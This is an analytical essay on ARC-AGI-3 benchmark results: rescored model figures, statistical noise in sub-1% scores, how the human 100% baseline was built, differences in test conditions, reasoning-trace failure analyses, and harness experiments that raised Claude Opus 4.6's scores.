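Grok 4.20's score rose instead, which is harder to explain. Its launch score of 0.00% means less than 0.005%. Grok could still have completed a level, since finishing a single first level right at the action limit would earn just under 0.005%. But to reach even 0.05%, the lowest score that rounds to 0.1%, its total would have had to grow at least tenfold. For the baseline change to do that, the median tester would have needed more than three times as many actions as the second-best tester on at least one of the levels Grok completed. That is possible on an unusual level, but it is a lot to assume in order to conclude that the Foundation only rescored the old runs.

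There are a few other candidates:

- **A new run.** If the Foundation ran the models again in April, scores could have moved in either direction by chance. This would account for everything in the table, but it would have cost around $20,000, and in June the Foundation decided against retesting because of the expense.
- **Changes to the games.** According to the changelog of the ARC Prize Foundation, 15 of the 25 public games received new versions on 14 April, the day of the rule change. If the private games changed too, the old recordings might no longer have matched them. The changelog covers only public games, so it doesn't settle the matter.
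- **An error.** Someone may have copied or calculated a figure wrongly in one of the reports. The two launch-week scores for Gemini make this easier to believe.

Neither the April announcement nor the changelog mentions a new run or explains the fall. The revised report still presents its figures as the scores "at release", so a reader who sees only that version wouldn't know that the ARC Prize Foundation had originally published different ones. An independent academic panel reviews the Foundation's methods, but not every individual result.

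The ARC Prize Foundation's summary of the rule change doesn't match the table either. In its announcement, the Foundation described the net effect as a marginal increase of 0.5 percentage points for both humans and AI. But the average across the four launch models rose from 0.22% to 0.30%, and none gained more than 0.25 points. An increase of half a point would have more than doubled every model's launch score, though it may be marginal for a human. The 0.5-point figure may refer to the public games, where the scorecards came from.

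GPT-5.4's fall shows that at least one score changed for some reason other than rescoring, and Opus 4.6's and Gemini's may have too. If rescoring alone caused those two changes, they would suggest that Gemini had completed a few levels quickly and Opus had completed more levels, but slowly. Opus's score doubled, as it would if the median tester had needed about 40% more actions than the second-best tester on the levels Opus completed, which is quite plausible in a group of ten people. Gemini's score barely moved, and under the new rules a model gains nothing from an unfinished game in which it had already matched the old baseline on every level it completed.

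### How much the lead is worth

In the launch report, Gemini was 0.11 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.4. Over 55 games, that gap equals about 6% of the score for one game. In a five-level game, the first level, a tutorial, is worth 6.7%, so GPT-5.4 would have led if it had completed one more of these at human efficiency. If the semi-private games have six or seven levels, it would have needed two more first levels or one more second level.

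The lead is no larger in the revised report, where Opus is 0.10 points ahead of Gemini. If the Foundation rounded both scores to one decimal place, the true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.2 points.

The Foundation ran each model once, so it did not directly measure how much the scores vary from run to run. We can roughly estimate the variation by assuming that Gemini's 0.37% came from three first levels at human efficiency and GPT-5.4's 0.26% from two. When successes are rare and independent, their number typically varies by about its square root, which is 1.7 levels for Gemini and 1.4 for GPT-5.4. The uncertainty in the gap between their scores is then about 0.28 percentage points, or two and a half times the gap itself.

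The scores would be steadier if the points came from many slow wins instead. If Gemini won twelve first levels and GPT-5.4 won eight or nine, all at twice the baseline, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.14 points, which is still more than the gap. Both uncertainty estimates would be too high if each model wins the same levels every time, which only repeated runs could show.

On the first estimate, the Foundation would need to run each model about 25 times to clearly distinguish a true difference of 0.11 points from chance. At launch prices, this would cost around $185,000 for Gemini and GPT-5.4 alone. The Foundation is a small non-profit and understandably doesn't do this, so the order of the models at this level means very little.

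Later results support this. In its analysis of the next two models, ARC Prize reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7's score was about a third of Opus 4.6's in the revised report. Opus 4.7 may really have been worse at these games, but a few lucky or unlucky early levels would be enough to produce the difference. A reader named Tre Smith replied to ARC Prize in June to ask what the margin of error was and whether scores this low could show that one model was ahead. The thread lists Opus 4.8 at 1.5% in one post and 1.4% in another.

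In its paper on ARC-AGI-2, its previous benchmark, the Foundation similarly treated scores below 5% as noise. That threshold doesn't carry over directly, because under RHAE a model can complete a fair number of levels slowly and still get a tiny score. Still, 5% on ARC-AGI-2 meant about six puzzles out of 120, whereas the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 in the launch report amounts to roughly one easy level.

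The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports near the top that no model reached 1%, which is true of all three sets of scores. Grok 4.20 also comes last in all three. Even that is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that completes the first level of two games in an average run would, by chance, complete none in about one run out of seven.

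## The human tests behind the 100% figure

All four launch models scored far below the 100% that ARC Prize reported for people, but the two figures are on different scales, as The Decoder warned at the time. A model's score is its average RHAE over 55 games. The human 100% means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game in the benchmark finished it.

### The test sessions

The ARC Prize Foundation recruited members of the public for paid sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco, without mentioning ARC Prize or AI testing. According to its report, *ARC-AGI-3*, it held 90-minute sessions on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. Participants received $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for every game they solved, and they got through about nine games on average. They had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to wrap up after 20 minutes and a limit of 30 minutes. They could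 restart the current level but couldn't return to earlier ones.

If fewer than two people finished a game, it went back to its developer, who could watch the replays to see where players had got stuck. The Foundation tested 414 candidate games this way and recorded 2,893 attempts totalling 428 hours of play. The final benchmark has 135 games, about a third as many.

The median attempt lasted 8.1 minutes when successful and 5.9 minutes when unsuccessful, so most people who failed stopped long before the time limit. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they solved, so it made financial sense to leave a hard game and try another. Some who gave up could probably have finished with more patience.

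The Foundation gives two totals for its participants, 486 in the report and 458 in the April post, and doesn't explain the difference in either. It excluded some low-effort sessions from its analysis, so the lower number may leave out the people in those sessions, but this is a guess.

In September 2026, ARC Prize published a third description of the study in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this time with "approximately 500" testers. A footnote refers readers to a "human testing paper", which is probably either the report, which has a chapter on the human tests, or the April post. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) cites the April post for the official human data.

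### How many people finished

The Foundation released human replays for only the 25 public games. Of the 342 plays, 145 (42%) ended in a full solution. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the plays, which the Foundation says is because it had been in testing since the July 2025 preview. Without lp85, the share rises to 45%.

The completion rate varied widely between games. Everyone finished r11l, while only two of 14 people finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The table shows how far people got in six of the games.

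| Game | Levels | Plays | Finished | Levels cleared by the ten who got furthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| vc33 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 3, 2, 0 |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 5, 5, 2, 1 |
| ka59 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 7, 7, 7, 6, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 6, 6, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 6 |

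The completion rates for bp35 and sp80 are similar, but most people got much further in bp35. At least ten of its 14 players cleared six or more of the nine levels, so most of them evidently understood the game and ran out of time, patience or ideas near the end. In sp80, most people never got past level 2. In ka59, three of ten people didn't clear a single level. Five of the public games had exactly ten plays, so the released lists cover everyone who tried them, and seven of those 50 plays ended with no level cleared, which is a score of zero.

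ARC Prize's page *Task sp80* lists humans at 100%, although ten of the 12 testers failed to finish the game. A score of 100% is much harder for a model to get. The model has to complete every level of every game by itself, at about the pace of the human baseline, whereas people get 100% if any two members of a panel finish.

On the older puzzles, too, people's average score was lower than the share of puzzles that at least one person solved. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an independent study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize highlighted another result of the study, that 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to each.

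People still did far better than the models of early 2026. They cleared 1,614 levels across the public games, about 63% of the levels in the games they played. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared at most about a quarter of the levels in its official run, though its games were harder. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* has data on five models that played the same public games as the people. Of the 183 public levels, 66 were never reached by any of these models, but at least two people cleared each of those 66.

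### The average tester's score

A direct comparison requires a human score under RHAE. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. They didn't show the calculation, and OpenAI had an interest in a low human score because the article defends one of its models against a poor result.

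The Foundation's replay table allows a rough check of OpenAI's 48%, because the levels a tester completed limit their score for the game. Someone who cleared eight of the nine levels of bp35, for example, could get at most 36/45, or 80%. If every tester had earned full marks on every level they cleared, the average over the 25 games would be between 59% and 64%. (The exact figure is unknown because the table omits the weakest plays of most games.) The actual average must be lower, because about half of all completed levels took more actions than the median. OpenAI's figure is three quarters to four fifths of this ceiling, which seems about right.

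The estimate is higher than the 42% of plays that ended in a full solution because people who stop partway still earn marks. The Foundation published individual results for re86, which five testers finished. Four scored 100%, and the fifth, who was slower, scored 89%.

The average tester's 48% on the public games is about 130 times Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 0.37%, while a reference of 100% is about 270 times that score. Both ratios are approximate. The semi-private games are harder than the public ones, so the average tester would probably score below 48% on them, and lower still under the launch rules, which used a faster baseline. But even if the average tester scored only 10% on the semi-private games, Gemini would be far behind.

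Scores on the public set give a fairer comparison, although they come from later models. A model would match the average tester at about 50%, well below the 100% that ARC Prize uses as its human reference. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public set, about a tenth of the average tester's score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness in July, a little over a quarter of the average tester's score.

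### Objections to the human baseline

The Foundation kept only games that people had finished, so humans would have scored 100% no matter how many candidate games people had failed to finish. The figure therefore reflects the selection rule and doesn't measure how good people are at such games in general. The Foundation states the rule openly, and it suits a benchmark meant to find things people can do and AI can't. The rule supports the claim that people can solve these games, but it doesn't establish how large the gap between people and models is.

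Requiring two successes in ten is also fairly lenient. If only one person in ten could finish a game, about 26% of random ten-person panels would still include at least two people who could. With 414 candidate games, and retests for those that developers had revised, some hard games could have passed because they happened to get an unusually good panel.

In an independent study, other people also finished the public games. Liu and colleagues paid online participants to think aloud while playing, and collected 144 complete solutions from 64 people, covering all 25 games. The conditions were more generous than the Foundation's, with up to 60 minutes per game and a tutorial on the controls. Participants also had to finish a practice game before they could take part. The researchers kept only successful runs, so their data can't show what share of people would succeed. But the solutions include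 bp35 and sp80, which only two of the Foundation's testers finished.

#### Counting only those who finished

The human baseline for a level comes only from the people who completed it. This matters most on the last levels, which carry the most weight in the score and have the fewest finishers. Only two of 14 players completed the final level of bp35. Both must have been among the best in the group, and the official "median" is the slower player's result.

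The April change from the second-best tester to the median made no difference on the last level of five public games (bp35, sp80, g50t, ka59 and su15), because only two or three people completed each of those levels. In the 15 games that fewer than half of the players finished, the typical tester has no action count for the last level because they never completed it.

Some of the ARC Prize Foundation's descriptions of the human baseline are too simple. The summary of its September post compares GPT-6 Astra with "the median tested human", but the body of the post explains that the median covers only players who completed the level. The Foundation's scoring documentation is more careful. It describes the baseline as "typical proficient human performance" and says it comes from real first attempts rather than theoretical speed-runs.

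There is no simple way to include the people who failed a level, because they have no action count for it and any number assigned to them would be arbitrary. The Foundation could still publish the average tester's RHAE next to the 100%, since it already has the data.

The objection has limited force for the launch scores. Most people cleared the early levels, so the baselines there come from a much larger share of the panel. A model that scored 0.37% probably earned most of that on those levels. A more lenient baseline on the final levels would not raise the score of a model that never reaches them.

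#### Excluding low-effort sessions

The Foundation excluded a small number of participants who had rushed through the games, often dropping the difficult ones to try more of the easy ones. It reasoned that they had misunderstood the payment scheme, but they may have favored easy games because each solved game paid the same $5. The Foundation doesn't publish the number of excluded sessions, so readers can't calculate how much they would have lowered the completion rate.

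It also counted an attempt only if the player took more than 30 actions and spent less than 30 minutes on it. The 2,893 attempts average about six per participant, though a session typically included nine games. People may have given up almost immediately in some of the missing attempts. If so, the 42% completion rate is somewhat too high, and so is OpenAI's 48%.

The human 100% would not change, because it depends only on whether two people finished. The baseline would barely change, since people who abandon a game early contribute to it on only a few levels. The filters clearly didn't remove every poor performance, because seven plays in which people cleared no levels remain.

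The testers were also volunteers from one city who were free to spend 90 minutes at a testing centre. The Foundation says it did not select them for special training or skills. In its April post, it calls the study "controlled" but also describes the testers for each game as a "small uncontrolled panel". Both descriptions are fair, because the test conditions were the same for everyone but the Foundation didn't try to match the panels to the wider population.

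### Did people and models have identical information?

In its April post, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that humans and AI "received identical information" and that neither had an advantage. It said both got the same "system prompt" and were told which actions were available. Neither knew that this was an ARC test. The Foundation's testing policy also says that it aims to follow exactly the same procedure for everyone.

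The claim is mostly right about the games' rules, which nobody explained to the human testers or the models. But the test conditions differed in several other ways.

| | Human testers | Models at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame | coloured picture | grid of numbers, as text |
| Moves | keys, buttons and clicks | written commands |
| Memory | their own, without a notepad | their visible replies and recent frames |
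| Time to think | up to 30 minutes per game | limited mainly by cost |
| Actions | no stated limit | five times the human count per level |
| Other games | about nine in one session | each game played from scratch |

Some testers may also have known more about the scoring. According to the report, people sometimes restarted a level after solving it to solve it more efficiently, so they evidently knew or guessed that the number of moves mattered. The models' prompt told them to win and didn't mention efficiency, and OpenAI notes that models have no information about how they will be scored. A model that tries a few extra moves to be sure of a rule is following its instructions, but those moves lower its score.

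People and AI systems seem to have differed less in their use of knowledge from outside the games. Liu and colleagues found that people compared a game to something familiar in 26% of their successful runs. Later AI systems did so in 22% of theirs. One person playing bp35, for instance, took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, then dropped the idea when it didn't work. The AI systems compared one game to peg solitaire and another to the puzzle Lights Out.

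#### A picture or a list of numbers

The picture and the text contain the same data, but the picture is much easier for a person to use. A person looking at the picture sees a vertical wall as one object. In the text, which runs row by row, each cell of the wall is 64 numbers away from the cell below it, so the model has to infer that the cells belong together. After a move, a person sees a block slide to the left, while the model has to compare two grids of 4,096 numbers to find the change.

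The Foundation argues in its report that neither perception nor the text format held the models back. It cites a version of the game tr87 in which Opus 4.6 scored 0% in the normal set-up and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, even though the model received the game through the same interface both times.

This shows that the text contains enough information to solve the game. But the Duke harness also let the model write and run Python code to search and transform earlier frames. A program can instantly find every cell that changed between two grids, which makes up for much of the disadvantage of not seeing a picture. The result therefore doesn't show that Opus could read the grids well enough without the code. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper about another agent that writes Python, argues, contrary to the Foundation, that perception matters more than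 planning in this benchmark.

According to The Decoder, Chollet responded to complaints about the test conditions by arguing that a general intelligence should be able to solve any new task without special help, as ordinary people do. This is a reasonable standard for AGI, but the people in the study also received the games in a form that suited them. The Foundation tested them only with pictures, so its data can't show how they would have done with the numbers.

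#### What each could remember

Human testers remembered what they learned from one move to the next, for example that a certain object changes the key. The models kept only what they had written in their replies, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote almost nothing in theirs. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, under the same restriction, had to interpret the game again on each turn.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame takes up at least 4,096 characters, one for each cell, so the record can hold at most 42 frames. On level 6 of vc33, a model that took about 50 actions, as a person does, would lose its first moves from the record before it finished the level. OpenAI described the harness as it was in July, so the limit at launch may have been different.

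The models had some advantages too. They could reread recent frames exactly, whereas a person has to rely on memory, and ARC Prize notes that its testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. The models also had no time limit and could reason for as long as their settings and budget allowed.

People, however, could carry experience from one game to the next. By the ninth game of a session, a tester had already played eight others from the same studio. Although each game's mechanics were unfamiliar, the tester would have learned that the first level is easy, that a shrinking bar probably counts moves, and that each level usually adds something new. The models had to start from nothing in all 55 games. The Foundation could estimate how much this practice helped by comparing how people did in games they played early and late in a session, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

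## What recorded games show about the models' mistakes

On 1 May 2026, ARC Prize published a study of 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the successors of two launch models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Both successors also scored below 1%. According to ARC Prize, the most common failure was that a model identified what a move did but never worked out how the move could help it win.

### How ARC Prize read the games

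ARC Prize records each run with the model's reasoning trace, the text it produced while choosing its moves. For the study, ARC Prize downloaded both models' recordings of the public games and wrote a strategy for each game as the correct answer. Coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) then compared the traces with these strategies to look for failures. ARC Prize looked for patterns across each model's games, then across the two models, and a person checked the findings.

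With 25 public games and two models, 160 recordings average about three per model per game, though ARC Prize doesn't give the breakdown. It also doesn't report how many games each failure appeared in, or how many of the agents' findings the human checker rejected. The examples it describes come from five games.

This method is good at finding where a run departed from a solution. But the agents were given the answer and told to find failures, so they could easily label a sensible but wrong guess a blunder. A human check can remove false findings but is less likely to catch mistakes the agents overlooked.

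### cd82: the effect without the rule

In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container to the right angle and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture in the top left corner. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified a key that rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored 0%.

Opus did something similar in cn04. By step 23 it had worked out that it needed to rotate a shape and then place it. But it tried to make whole shapes overlap, which was not the goal, and by step 60 it was following false signs of progress in the top row.

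ARC Prize concluded that the models observe well enough but can't combine their observations into a working understanding of the game. This may overstate how well they observe. A month later, in its notes on Opus 4.8, ARC Prize wrote that the model read the games as objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had seen pictures. A player who sees a picture of a bucket and some paint has less to build a rule from than one who sees a container with an open side. By September, ARC Prize was describing how GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar mechanics into useful working models, so the weakness did not last.

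### ls20: the wrong game

ls20 is the game of matching symbols on a map with a limited supply of moves. GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, the arcade game in which a ball bounces off a paddle and knocks out bricks. It scored 0%.

ARC Prize found models comparing the games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Pong and others throughout the recordings. In the game cd82, GPT-5.5 fixated on falling-sand games and Flood-It, a colour-filling puzzle. ARC Prize argues that the model built a complete theory of the game from a passing visual resemblance, then wasted actions testing moves that made sense only in the other game.

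The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* goes further and says that the Breakout assumption made progress impossible. But GPT-5.5 was tentative in the sentence quoted from the trace, writing that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,'" after considering something else. People make such guesses too, like the bp35 player who thought of Mario's pipes. A few key presses should have been enough to rule out Breakout, because the player in ls20 can move up and down a map, while a Breakout paddle only slides sideways. The comparison itself was harmless, but if ARC Prize has read the run correctly, GPT-5.5 made the mistake of continuing to act on it.

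### ka59: a win for the wrong reason

Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of ka59 in 37 actions using the incorrect theory that a click teleported its character. The game is about matching shapes and pushing, but the first level was easy enough to clear with the wrong theory. On level 2, which required the real mechanic, Opus followed a rule based on its theory, "click each target to fill it", and did not recover.

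Opus scored 2.04% on the game for winning the first of its seven levels. That level carries 1/28 of the total score, so Opus earned about 57% of what it was worth. The human baseline must therefore have been about 28 actions.

Ten wins like this one, spread over the 55 semi-private games, would give a total of 0.37%, the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's launch score. Nobody outside the Foundation knows whether Gemini earned its points this way, but a model could get that score without understanding any of the games.

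Opus understood more of ar25 than of ka59, but its score of 0.15% was about a fourteenth of its ka59 score. By step 4 it had correctly worked out that movements on level 1 were mirrored, and it cleared the level. On level 2 it discovered at step 227 that the mirror's axis could move, but then began inventing rules about punching holes. If ar25 has between six and ten levels, like the other public games, Opus took roughly three and a half to six times the baseline number of actions on level 1, the level it had understood.

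ARC Prize took these two games as evidence that early progress is a noisy sign of comprehension. Early levels carry little weight, which limits how much a lucky win can add to a score. But the weighting doesn't distinguish lucky wins from those based on understanding, and at scores below 1%, most of the points probably come from early levels.

People also win with wrong theories. Liu and colleagues collected 144 complete human solutions and recorded 15 cases in which a player accepted a wrong conclusion about how the game worked. Players corrected 11 of these conclusions. The researchers saw no correction in the other four cases, but the player still finished the game. Players also recovered from 916 of the 1,002 attempts that missed their goal.

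These figures show that false starts are a normal part of solving these games, but they can't be compared directly with the models' failures because they leave out anyone who failed because of a wrong theory. Liu and colleagues also describe an AI system built on Claude that handled ar25 quite differently from Opus 4.7. It stated that the goal was unknown, tried aligning a shape with a target or fitting it into a template, and used the results to identify the win condition.

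### Two opposite habits

ARC Prize also found that the two models tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 was better at discovering simple mechanics quickly, but it settled on a wrong theory and pursued it aggressively. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and was more likely to state the right one, but it rarely turned that idea into a plan.

In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then kept guessing that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi. In ka59, it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character that the player could switch to, but never settled on that interpretation. According to ARC Prize, GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its many observations into any short theory, whereas Opus compressed them into the wrong one.

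This account doesn't quite fit the diagnosis of ls20, because when a model keeps switching between Tetris, Frogger and Pong, no single one of them dominates its play.

The comparison between the models is also the least reliable part of the study, because their traces came from different set-ups. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning traces in the default tests, so ARC Prize used a separate "analysis mode" designed to draw out more explicit descriptions of how the model interpreted the game and what it would try next. Having to keep describing its interpretation may well have led GPT-5.5 to produce more interpretations, which could explain some of its apparent indecision. Its official score comes from runs without reasoning traces.

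Some independent evidence links indecision with failure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* examined the traces of a later agent on the public games. The agent reformulated its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, compared with once on levels it cleared. In vc33, it declared the game unsolvable after 739 actions and then made another 1,240 moves. The paper attributes this to misperception of the game's hidden rules. But an agent stuck for hundreds of moves has more opportunities to change its goal, so the repeated changes may be a result of being stuck rather than the cause.

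### Do the findings apply to the launch models?

ARC Prize has not published a comparable study of the four launch models, and its launch report contains no analysis of their replays. Such a study would have material to draw on, since ARC Prize's *Task wa30*, the page for one of the public games, has a table for published model runs with a column for replays. Soon after the launch, people who watched some of Claude's replays remarked that it had mistaken its dwindling supply of moves for progress, and in one case for a bridge it was building. This closely resembles Opus 4.7's mistake in cn04, but a few amusing replays can't show how common the mistake was.

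It is reasonable to expect similar mistakes from GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, because their successors came from the same companies, played under the same official prompt and scored about as badly. The study provides no such link to Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.20.

*DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of discovery in text-based games, includes a side test with five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules, although it did very badly in its official ARC-AGI-3 run. The result suggests that Gemini could discover hidden rules when it didn't also have to find objects in a grid of numbers.

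*DiG-bench* calls the comparison crude because some of the original puzzles are spatial and have no exact equivalent in text. Removing the grid may have removed some of the reasoning the puzzles require, as well as the perception. Short strings also take up far less of a model's memory than full frames, so the test can't separate the difficulty of seeing from the difficulty of remembering.

ARC Prize's examples all come from the public games. The same habits could cause more failures in the harder semi-private games, or most failures there might have other causes, but outsiders have no way to check.

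### What a trace leaves out

A reasoning trace records only part of a model's thinking. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI game development, notes that AI companies generally don't release the raw reasoning of their leading models, so it analyses model behaviour from summaries, visible replies and actions. If a trace never mentions turning the bucket before dipping it, the model may still have considered the idea and rejected it.

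The online copies can be shorter still because, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*, the test software trims long reasoning fields to fit each action's data within 16 kilobytes before sending it to ARC Prize's server. The complete replies remain on the computer that ran the test, so someone who checks the study against online replays may be reading less than the model wrote.

Readers also can't tell from the traces whether a model failed to learn something or its harness deleted what it had learned. If the standard harness already had its July limit of about 42 frames, Opus's discovery at step 227 of ar25 would have dropped out of the record about 40 moves later, unless Opus repeated it in a later reply. Forgetting could therefore explain part of what ARC Prize describes as drifting into invented rules.

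The same limit matters in ka59. Opus spent 37 actions on level 1, so the record of that level would have started to disappear soon after level 2 began. If Opus kept restating its teleport theory in its replies, the theory would have stayed in the record after the moves that could have disproved it were gone.

Truncation explains cd82 much less well. Opus learned the two keys' effects within two steps of each other, and both observations would have stayed in the record for dozens of moves, but Opus did not combine them in that time.

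Memory could also explain some of the contrast between the models. A model that rereads its own confident notes every turn will tend to stick to them, while one that has lost its earlier reasoning has to interpret the game again and may take it for Tetris on one turn and Frogger on the next. ARC Prize doesn't say how much of GPT-5.5's commentary carried over between turns in analysis mode, so the traces aren't enough to tell whether memory contributed. The study prompted OpenAI to examine games played by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI attributed much of the similar confusion it found to lost memory. To test that explanation, researchers have to keep the model the same and change only what it can remember.

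## Experiments that changed the harness

Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in its official run at launch. With a different harness, the same model scored 42.4% on the public games. The public games are easier, and the new harness supplied tools and hints as well as memory, so only part of the increase can be attributed to restoring the memory that the official harness had removed.

### What the official harness discarded

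In July 2026 OpenAI traced much of GPT-5.6 Sol's confusion to two features of the official software. One was that the software discarded the model's private reasoning between turns. Suppose a model spends 2,000 words working out that one key turns a container and that the container has to face the paint, then replies "ACTION3". On the next turn it sees the new frame and its old command but not its reasoning, so it has to work out both facts again. OpenAI saw Sol spend a long time on each move and still make little progress.

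The other was rolling truncation, which dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, or about 42 frames. This removed the model's early observations and kept its input nearly full for most of a long game. According to OpenAI, a nearly full input can make a model slightly worse.

OpenAI was describing the July software. The launch runs almost certainly discarded private reasoning too, since according to the launch prompt only the reply would carry over. It is less clear how much earlier play the models could see in March. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's reference agents get a window of ten messages, which holds only the last three to five boards. If the official launch runs used that window, the models could look back about a tenth as far as OpenAI's figure implies. But "reference agents" may mean the sample programs for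 developers rather than the official test software.

The official harness did not explicitly invite models to take notes until its new prompt in June. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) quotes the wording from the September version of the code, which tells the model to include "any context you want to carry forward" along with its action. Experiments that build on the official harness from July or later therefore start with more favorable conditions than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had in March.

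Truncation at 175,000 characters can't explain a failure on a short first level. If the human count is eight actions, the official limit stops the model after 40, and 40 single frames still fit in the record. A model that got stuck there still had everything that had happened in its context, except its own earlier reasoning. With a ten-message window, it would have lost most of the frames as well.

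### Opus 4.6 with the Duke harness

Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. A team at Duke University wrote one that keeps the history of play outside the conversation and lets the model run Python code on it. For example, the model can find out when a symbol changed by writing a few lines of code that compare thirty frames and print the move number, instead of rereading the frames. With this harness, the model solved all three games in about as many actions as people take.

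The Foundation then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. Duke's harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on the variant of tr87, but the score stayed at 0.0% on bp35. The Foundation concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that engineered harnesses are not a useful measure of progress towards AGI, because success on games their developers have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

Its own example only partly supports this. The researchers had no access to the rest of the public set while they were building the Duke harness, so both tr87 and bp35 were new to them. The harness failed on bp35 but came close to full marks on tr87. The Foundation describes the results as extremely bimodal, but two games are too few to show which outcome was more common.

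The bp35 result is more informative about the model. Few of the human testers finished that game, but most got far into it. Opus had its full history and could run code but still scored zero, so it lacked something other than memory.

### Symbolica's agents

On launch day, the AI company Symbolica published a much broader result for the same model, Opus 4.6. *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08% on the 25 public games, at a cost of $1,005. The model cleared 113 of 182 levels and finished seven games.

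Symbolica's harness runs several copies of the model with different jobs. One copy, the orchestrator, never interacts with the game directly. It assigns tasks to four others (Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver), which send back short written summaries and record their hypotheses and findings in a shared database. The orchestrator can follow a plan through a long game because its own record holds summaries, which take up far less space than frames.

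Symbolica compared its 36% with the official 0.25%, which had cost $8,900, but Symbolica ran the public games and the official run covered the 55 semi-private ones. Symbolica spent about $40 per game and the Foundation about $162. Under the official harness, Opus 4.8 later scored about three times as high on the public games as on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held for Opus 4.6, it would have scored around 1% on the public games, still far below 36%.

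The scores for individual games are more informative, because they include games in which ARC Prize had recorded failures by the newer Opus 4.7. In the official harness, Opus 4.7 scored 0% on cd82, where it never combined turning the container with dipping it. Opus 4.6 scored 70% on that game with Symbolica's harness. Opus 4.6 also scored 83% on ar25, compared with 0.15% for Opus 4.7, and 65% on ka59, compared with 2%. Opus 4.7 may have been weaker at these games than its predecessor, but hardly by that much. Opus 4.6 could evidently make the combinations that ARC Prize had found missing, at least when other copies of it were proposing and testing ideas.

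The scores also help test the Foundation's claim about unseen games. Outside developers had known ls20, ft09 and vc33 since the previous year, and Symbolica's approach had solved all three before the launch. The harness averaged 34% on these three games and 36% on the other 22, though it should have done much better on the three if it depended on knowing the games. Symbolica may have seen some of the 22 early, and the Foundation changed at least ls20 between the preview and the launch, but the scores don't suggest that the harness works only on familiar games.

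The harness didn't work on every game. Opus scored 0.22% on bp35, about a tenth of what the first level alone is worth. On r11l, which all ten human testers finished, it scored 4.8%, exactly the value of the first of the game's six levels.

### PRO-LONG

Fox and colleagues, the same Duke team, later built a simpler harness called PRO-LONG, which raised Opus 4.6's score to 42.4%. After every action, the software adds the action, the level, the score, the model's short plan and the resulting board to a text file, and it never deletes or summarises anything. The model searches the file with ordinary text search or Python, so the record can be far longer than the model could read at once. Some of these files grew to 320,000 lines.

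The complete record also lets a model check its theories. In one run, Claude Fable 5 wrote a simulation of the game s5i5, replayed its recorded moves there, and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. When they differed, it revised its theory. A model that can see only its latest frames can't run this check on its early moves.

PRO-LONG's lead over Symbolica is smaller than it appears in the headline scores. Fox and colleagues rescored Symbolica's run under the later rules and got 39.0%, about three points below PRO-LONG. They also report large swings between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs with PRO-LONG, but would score 60.1% if only its best attempt at each game counted.

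To measure how much the log helped, the team ran a comparison agent that had the same coding tools and could keep its own files, but got no automatic record of play. It scored 15.7 to 21.0 points lower, depending on the model. Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with the log, which implies that an ordinary coding agent using the same model would score between 21% and 27%, at least half as much.

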